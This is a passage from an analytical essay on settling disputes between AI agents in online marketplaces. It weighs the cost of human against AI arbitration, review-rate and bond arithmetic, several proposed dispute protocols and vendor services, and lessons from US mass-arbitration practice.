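Far fewer of them know the technology. The AAA counts 213 technology specialists. On 29 July 2026 it launched a Web3 Panel for disputes over smart contracts, digital assets and agentic commerce. The announcement, AAA (2026), names five initial members, including the law professor David Hoffman and Google Cloud's head of Web3 strategy. The association is still recruiting and has not given a total. If those five worked full-time on one-hour cases, they would decide 7,500 a year. In September, AAA (2026) announced another 103 panelists, about 2% of the roster, in five fields from construction to labour.

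Not every dispute needs an arbitrator. Taobao's jurors were ordinary users, and people without legal training can see that two rows in a file describe the same company. Far fewer people will be able to rule on an agent's authority or on which country's law applies, and a marketplace would waste their time by giving them disputes that an ordinary user could settle by looking at a file.

### When is a case worth a person's hour?

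Suppose a human ruling costs 50 dollars more than a model's and is 10 percentage points less likely to be wrong. On a 1,000-dollar dispute, the human judge prevents an average loss of 100 dollars, twice the extra cost. The human ruling breaks even when the dispute is worth 50 ÷ 0.10 = 500 dollars. For the supplier records, the human judge would prevent an average loss of only 4 dollars, so a judge paid 50 dollars an hour would have to finish in less than five minutes to justify the cost.

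The 10 points are a generous assumption. A reviewer with automation bias may add nothing, and then no stake is large enough to justify the review. The test is also cruder for a marketplace than for the two parties, because a wrong ruling on the 40-dollar file gives the money to the wrong side rather than destroying it. The harm to the marketplace comes later, when honest sellers raise their prices or leave.

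A small case can still be worth hearing if the ruling helps decide others. Suppose a judge decides whether "deduplicated" data can contain 6% near-duplicates, and the marketplace adds the answer to its AI judge's instructions. If that makes the model 10 percentage points more accurate in 13 disputes of this size, the ruling prevents 52 dollars of mistakes and covers its cost. The marketplace should therefore give its judges the question that comes up most often, which may not be the one with the most money at stake.

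### Reviewing one dispute in twenty

A human ruling can also be worth the effort because it discourages people from cheating. Tax offices audit only some returns, but the chance of an audit affects people who are never audited.

Let *g* be what a seller gains by cheating and *q* the chance that a person reviews the case. A seller who is caught loses a bond *B* and doesn't keep the gain. On average, cheating then earns *g*(1 − *q*) − *qB*, which is a loss when

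*B* > *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If a seller gains 40 dollars by sending a worthless file, and people review 5% of disputes, the bond must exceed 40 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 760 dollars to deter this. More reviewers allow smaller bonds. The table is based on 10 million disputes a year and one hour per review.

| Share of disputes reviewed | Bond needed to deter a 40-dollar cheat | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than $3,960 | 67 |
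| 5% | More than $760 | 333 |
| 10% | More than $360 | 667 |
| 50% | More than $40 | 3,333 |

The judges review only disputes, so the buyer first has to notice the fraud and complain. If only half of cheated buyers do, the chance that a fraud is reviewed falls to 2.5% and the bond has to exceed 1,560 dollars. Drawing the 5% sample from all one billion deals would avoid this problem but would take about 33,000 judges.

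The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a cheat. If the reviewer misses one in five, the bond has to exceed 960 dollars. Wrongly penalising honest sellers is a harder problem to fix. A seller who honestly thought that "deduplicated" meant "no two rows are identical" might lose hundreds of dollars over a 40-dollar job because one judge read the word differently. A large bond therefore suits cases where the judge can prove dishonesty, such as an empty file or a forged log. In a judgment dispute, a seller who loses should return the payment but keep the bond.

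Honest sellers must also be able to afford the bond. A seller with 300 of these jobs awaiting payment would need 228,000 dollars in separate bonds to back 12,000 dollars' worth of work. A single bond for all 300 could be much smaller. If the seller cheats on every job and every buyer complains, judges will review about 15 cases, so the seller is almost certain to lose the bond. A bond of slightly more than 11,400 dollars is enough to cancel the gain from the other 285. But the marketplace would have to limit how many jobs one bond can cover, and keep the money locked until none of those jobs can still be reviewed.

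A cash penalty is the hardest kind to escape by taking a new identity, because the cheat has already lost the money. New identities are a bigger problem if sellers with a good record can post smaller bonds, which is the obvious way to make bonds affordable. A fake reputation can cost just a few cents, so a cheat could buy a good record and qualify for the smaller bond.

### Bonds, panels and a thousand-dollar line

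Several proposed systems would settle most disputes cheaply and pass the rest to a more careful judge. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, the seller places a stake in escrow before doing the work. The work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. An algorithm then tries to settle the dispute. If it can't, a panel of "human experts or AI agents" decides, and the contract releases the money or takes the loser's stake. If someone finds an error after the deadline, the seller keeps the payment but loses reputation.

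The framework doesn't set the size of the bond or panel, the length of the deadline, or when the panel must include people. The matching bond is also a problem for small buyers. With a 760-dollar stake on the supplier records, the buyer would have to risk 760 dollars to recover 40, which makes sense only if the buyer is more than 95% sure of winning. A bond large enough to deter dishonest sellers can therefore also deter most of the buyers they cheat from filing a dispute, unless the buyer's bond is much smaller than the seller's.

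Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They worry that safety could become a "luxury good" if careful checking costs more. They want a minimum standard for every user, with mandatory checks in areas such as financial transactions. They also warn about alarm fatigue, in which overseers who get too many requests start approving them by habit. Sending more cases to the same people can therefore make each ruling worse.

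*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), short for Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, gives actual numbers and divides deals into three levels. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Stone submitted it as an individual, and the task force has not adopted it. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the arbitrators. The draft credits its architecture to a brainstorming session among nine AI agents, and it requires a 90-day trial to test the thresholds before any full launch.

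Deals on the lowest level settle at once, and nobody can dispute them. On the middle level, a buyer has 72 hours to object and pays 10% of the price to file, at least 1 dollar and at most 100. Code decides complaints that the records can prove, such as a broken signature. A panel of AI arbitrators decides the rest within four hours. A deal on this level worth more than 1,000 dollars moves to the top level. There, a buyer has 14 days to object, the fee is between 50 and 1,000 dollars, and a human panel has 24 hours to rule. Either side can appeal once, for one and a half times the original fee.

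The dispute over the supplier records would go to the middle level, with a 4-dollar filing fee. The panel could order a partial refund, so the buyer might get back exactly 2.40 dollars. But the buyer would not be guaranteed a human judge. Even if the parties mark a requirement as needing human review, a dispute below 1,000 dollars still goes to the AI panel under the draft. Stone describes that panel as a model plus a "curated checker", but does not specify whether the checker is a person.

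Stone's worked example raises doubts about the quality of the rulings. A business asks its agent to book a 250-dollar hotel room in "Portland". The agent books one in Maine, but the business wanted Oregon. The panel blames the vague instruction, returns 175 dollars to the business and lets the hotel keep 75. The business also loses half of its 25-dollar filing fee. Yet the business's own agent made the mistake, and the hotel supplied the room that agent had booked. Under ordinary agency law, the business would probably have to pay for the room.

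The pay for human arbitrators looks far too low. They receive 2% of the deal's value, or about 20 dollars on a deal just over the 1,000-dollar threshold. If three people share that for an hour's work, each earns less than 7 dollars. Forfeited filing fees may add to this, but only when the person who filed loses. The threshold is also hard to justify for a panel. If each member costs 50 dollars and the panel is 10 percentage points more accurate than a model, a three-member panel is worth its cost only on deals above 1,500 dollars.

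The draft contradicts itself about what happens when the panel misses its deadline. A table of settings gives the buyer a refund, but the text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel. If a missed deadline leads to a refund, a company can win thousands of weak cases by filing them all on the same day. To decide 50,000 one-hour cases within 24 hours, the system would need 6,250 single judges, each working an eight-hour day, or three times as many if they sat in panels of three. Keeping the money in escrow removes this incentive but leaves honest sellers waiting to be paid.

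An earlier internet draft, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (ADP) (Kotecha, 2025), sets out how agents send claims, evidence and rulings to a dispute service. It has no levels based on value. Instead, the parties choose expert determination, binding arbitration, mediation or a mixture in advance. This draft was also an individual submission, and it expired in April 2026.

Kotecha proposes that services publish a register of their human and AI judges, listing each judge's qualifications and current workload, so that an agent could see the queue before agreeing to join it. In the sample entries, a fictional retired judge has room for ten cases at a time, while a fictional AI judge has decided 15,420 and responds within five minutes. Kotecha recommends panels that mix human and AI judges, and the sample award comes from a panel of two AI judges and one human. But such a panel still needs a person's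 time for every case. If each case took that person an hour, the billion deals would again require 6,670 human judges. The two AI judges could also outvote the human whenever they agreed with each other.

### What the vendors promise

Some companies already advertise similar services for agents. Their descriptions are sales material, and neither company below has published results showing how accurate its rulings are.

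ArbitrateX promises a ruling from Anthropic's model Claude in under 60 seconds, and the money in escrow then moves according to that ruling. The loser is charged 2% of the disputed amount. Human arbitrators take ambiguous cases and disputes over 500 dollars, and are supposed to answer within three hours. The 500-dollar threshold matches the break-even point in the cost test, but the 2% fee on a dispute of that size raises only 10 dollars, so subscriptions have to cover the rest. If a human ruling costs 50 dollars, four of them would use up the 199-dollar monthly fee for a plan with unlimited disputes. The 49-dollar plan includes only AI rulings. Whether a customer gets a human judge therefore seems to depend on the subscription as well as the case, which would make human judging close to the luxury good that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

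In February, Abba Baba (2026) had a dispute system on a test network. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, such as a file that never arrived, and a small Claude model decides the others. A company administrator steps in only if the model is unavailable or unsure, so if the model is confident but wrong, the losing party can't appeal to the administrator. The parties have five minutes to object by default, though they can extend the deadline. Five minutes is enough time for a program to find the near-duplicates, but not for anyone to discover that the phone numbers were wrong.

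When only disputed deals wait for a human judge, 99% of the money in the example moves without delay, and the sellers in dispute can keep working while a judge considers their case. A wait of two or three days is hard on a seller with little cash, but it doesn't slow everyone else's trade. The company's objection that the judges' queue would slow down the whole network would be true if every deal had to wait for a person.

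Abba Baba also takes three points off the loser's public score, which limits how large a job an agent can take. Agents with fewer than ten points, including those with negative scores, can take jobs of up to 10 dollars. Losing points therefore doesn't restrict an agent that cheats only on jobs this small, even if it keeps the same identity.

| Design | Who decides first | When a person decides | What the buyer risks by complaining |
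|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | An algorithm | Perhaps, on the panel that hears unsettled cases | A bond equal to the seller's |
| Stone, up to $1,000 | Code, then an AI panel | No guarantee of one | A fee of $1 to $100 |
| Stone, above $1,000 | Code, then a human panel | Whenever code can't settle it | A fee of $50 to $1,000 |
| Kotecha | Whoever the parties chose | If the parties chose one | Left to the service |
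| ArbitrateX | An AI model | Ambiguous cases and those over $500, on the dearer plan | 2% of the amount |
| Abba Baba | Fixed rules, then an AI model | If the model fails or is unsure | Three points off its score |

### When filing costs almost nothing

All these designs could fail if agents file far more complaints than people would. An agent can draft 10,000 complaints for less than the cost of one human ruling. American companies have already faced a similar problem in mass arbitration, in which lawyers file many similar claims against one company at once. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) defines mass arbitration as at least 25 such claims by consumers or workers, or at least 100 in other disputes, including those between businesses.

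The AAA received about 280,000 mass arbitration claims in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025, according to its *Mass Arbitration in Transition*. The number of mass filings fell only from 92 to 88. The number of claims varies so much because a single filing can contain tens of thousands of them, so an average year is a poor guide to how many judges to hire.

Arbitrators coped mainly because they seldom had to rule. Of the 6,360 consumer cases that closed in 2025 after reaching individual hearings, 72% settled and about 21% ended when the claimant withdrew. Fewer than 1%, or at most 63 cases, ended in an arbitrator's award. In 96% of the settlements, the parties agreed before an arbitrator was appointed. eBay also resolved most disputes without a staff ruling.

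But a company may settle even if the claims against it are weak. The business normally pays most of the fees, so National Law Review argues that law firms can put enormous pressure on a company whatever the merits of the claims. Suppose 10,000 buyers each demand 40 dollars from one seller, and the seller must pay 100 dollars in fees to defend each case. Fighting would cost a million dollars and paying the claims would cost 400,000, so even a seller who had done nothing wrong would save money by paying. Lawyers have to find and sign up thousands of clients before they can apply this pressure, but a company that runs 100,000 buying agents already has those clients.

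Companies have resisted mass filings with test cases, penalties for frivolous claims and refusals to pay the fees, according to Mondaq. In one mass filing, Samsung refused to pay its share of the fees for almost all of the claimants. The AAA closed the cases after the claimants declined to pay Samsung's share themselves, and a federal appeals court reversed an order that would have forced Samsung to arbitrate and pay. Writing in *The Advocate* for a law firm that represents claimants, Freiman, Gardner and colleagues (2026) accuse companies of undermining mass arbitration with clauses about small claims courts. Requiring the respondent to pay for every case therefore lets claimants use the fees to put pressure on it, but if the respondent can refuse to pay, claimants may be left without a judge.

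Charging the person who files restrains agents better, but it hits small claims hardest. Under Stone's draft, a buyer seeking 2.40 dollars back for the near-duplicates would pay 4 dollars to file. If losing means forfeiting the whole fee, filing is worthwhile only with a better than 62.5% chance of winning. The AAA instead charges claimants in a mass filing a flat 3,125 dollars at the start, which is 125 dollars each for a group of 25 and about 31 cents each for a group of 10,000. At that stage, the fee discourages small groups more than the huge ones that cause the strain. If the cases continue, claimants face further fees of up to 200 dollars per consumer, and people who can't afford them can apply for a waiver.

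Stone adds two other restrictions. An agent can report a problem, but only its principal, or someone the principal has authorised, can file the dispute. This puts a person or company behind each complaint, though a principal who doesn't know that its agent made a 40-dollar purchase may miss the deadline. Stone also limits each principal's complaints to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. A company that buys a million files a month could file 5,000 complaints, but a small firm that buys 100 could presumably file none, because its limit would be less than one. A limit like this needs a minimum number of complaints that everyone can file, but principals could then get around it by creating new identities, because each one brings its own allowance.

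### Deciding many cases at once

Judges can save far more time by grouping similar disputes than by reading faster. In the AAA's mass cases, a process arbitrator first settles questions that all the claims share, such as which version of the contract applies, and individual arbitrators then hear whatever remains. Agents' disputes should be easier to group, because a marketplace can see from its records that 10,000 buyers received the same file from the same seller under the same wording. A judge could spend ten hours deciding what "deduplicated" meant, and someone could then spend one minute per order confirming that it matched. That would take about 177 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at one hour per dispute.

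If the cases differ more, the judge can decide a few typical ones first, which American lawyers call bellwether cases. The results may lead everyone else to settle, or the rules may make those results binding on the remaining claims. Making them binding saves more work, but it can decide a claim before the claimant has said anything.

In October 2024, in *Heckman v. Live Nation*, a US appeals court refused to enforce an agreement that required Ticketmaster customers to bring claims to a new arbitration company, New Era ADR. Rulings in early test cases would guide the decisions in later ones, whose claimants had taken no part in the test cases. Vierra's *Mass Arbitration Procedures After Faulty Live Nation Ruling* lists this as the first of four features that together made the agreement unfair in the court's view. The judges called the rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory,"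 according to Inside Class Actions (2024). As a separate ground, they held that the procedure wasn't arbitration of the kind the Federal Arbitration Act covers.

New Era's business model made it look less neutral. *The Fight Against the Hurdles of Mass Arbitration* notes that a company could pay New Era an annual subscription instead of a fee for each claim. Claimants then couldn't raise the company's bill by filing more claims, but New Era depended for revenue on the businesses that kept getting sued. It also openly presented itself as protection against mass arbitration. Dispute-resolution services that sell subscriptions to agent marketplaces could have the same conflict of interest.

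Live Nation (2025) asked the Supreme Court to take the case and warned of severe consequences for arbitration. The court declined in October 2025, according to the article *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment*. The *Heckman* ruling doesn't forbid every form of grouping. Later decisions, including one involving the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, rejected similar challenges to the AAA's and JAMS's rules for coordinating mass filings (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). *Heckman* also concerned consumers who had no real chance to negotiate, and a court might be less protective of two companies whose agents had compared several marketplaces.

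Stone's draft has a milder version of test rulings. It requires arbitrators to look up earlier decisions on similar orders and either follow them or explain why the new case is different. A mistaken early ruling would then do less damage than if it were binding, though AI arbitrators might still follow it in thousands of cases before a person noticed. Choosing test cases at random prevents the seller from picking the buyers with the weakest complaints and settling quietly with the others.

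Agents could make test rulings fairer than they were at New Era. Telling 10,000 people about a test case and waiting for their replies is slow and expensive, but 10,000 agents can receive the draft ruling at once and reply within a minute. Each could accept it or explain in 100 words why its case is different. One buyer's order might have set a limit of 1% duplicates, or another might have bought the file only for its phone numbers. If 100 buyers had such a reason, a judge could give each of them an hour and finish in about three weeks. The marketplace would have to make objecting free and charge only the agents whose reasons turned out to be invented.
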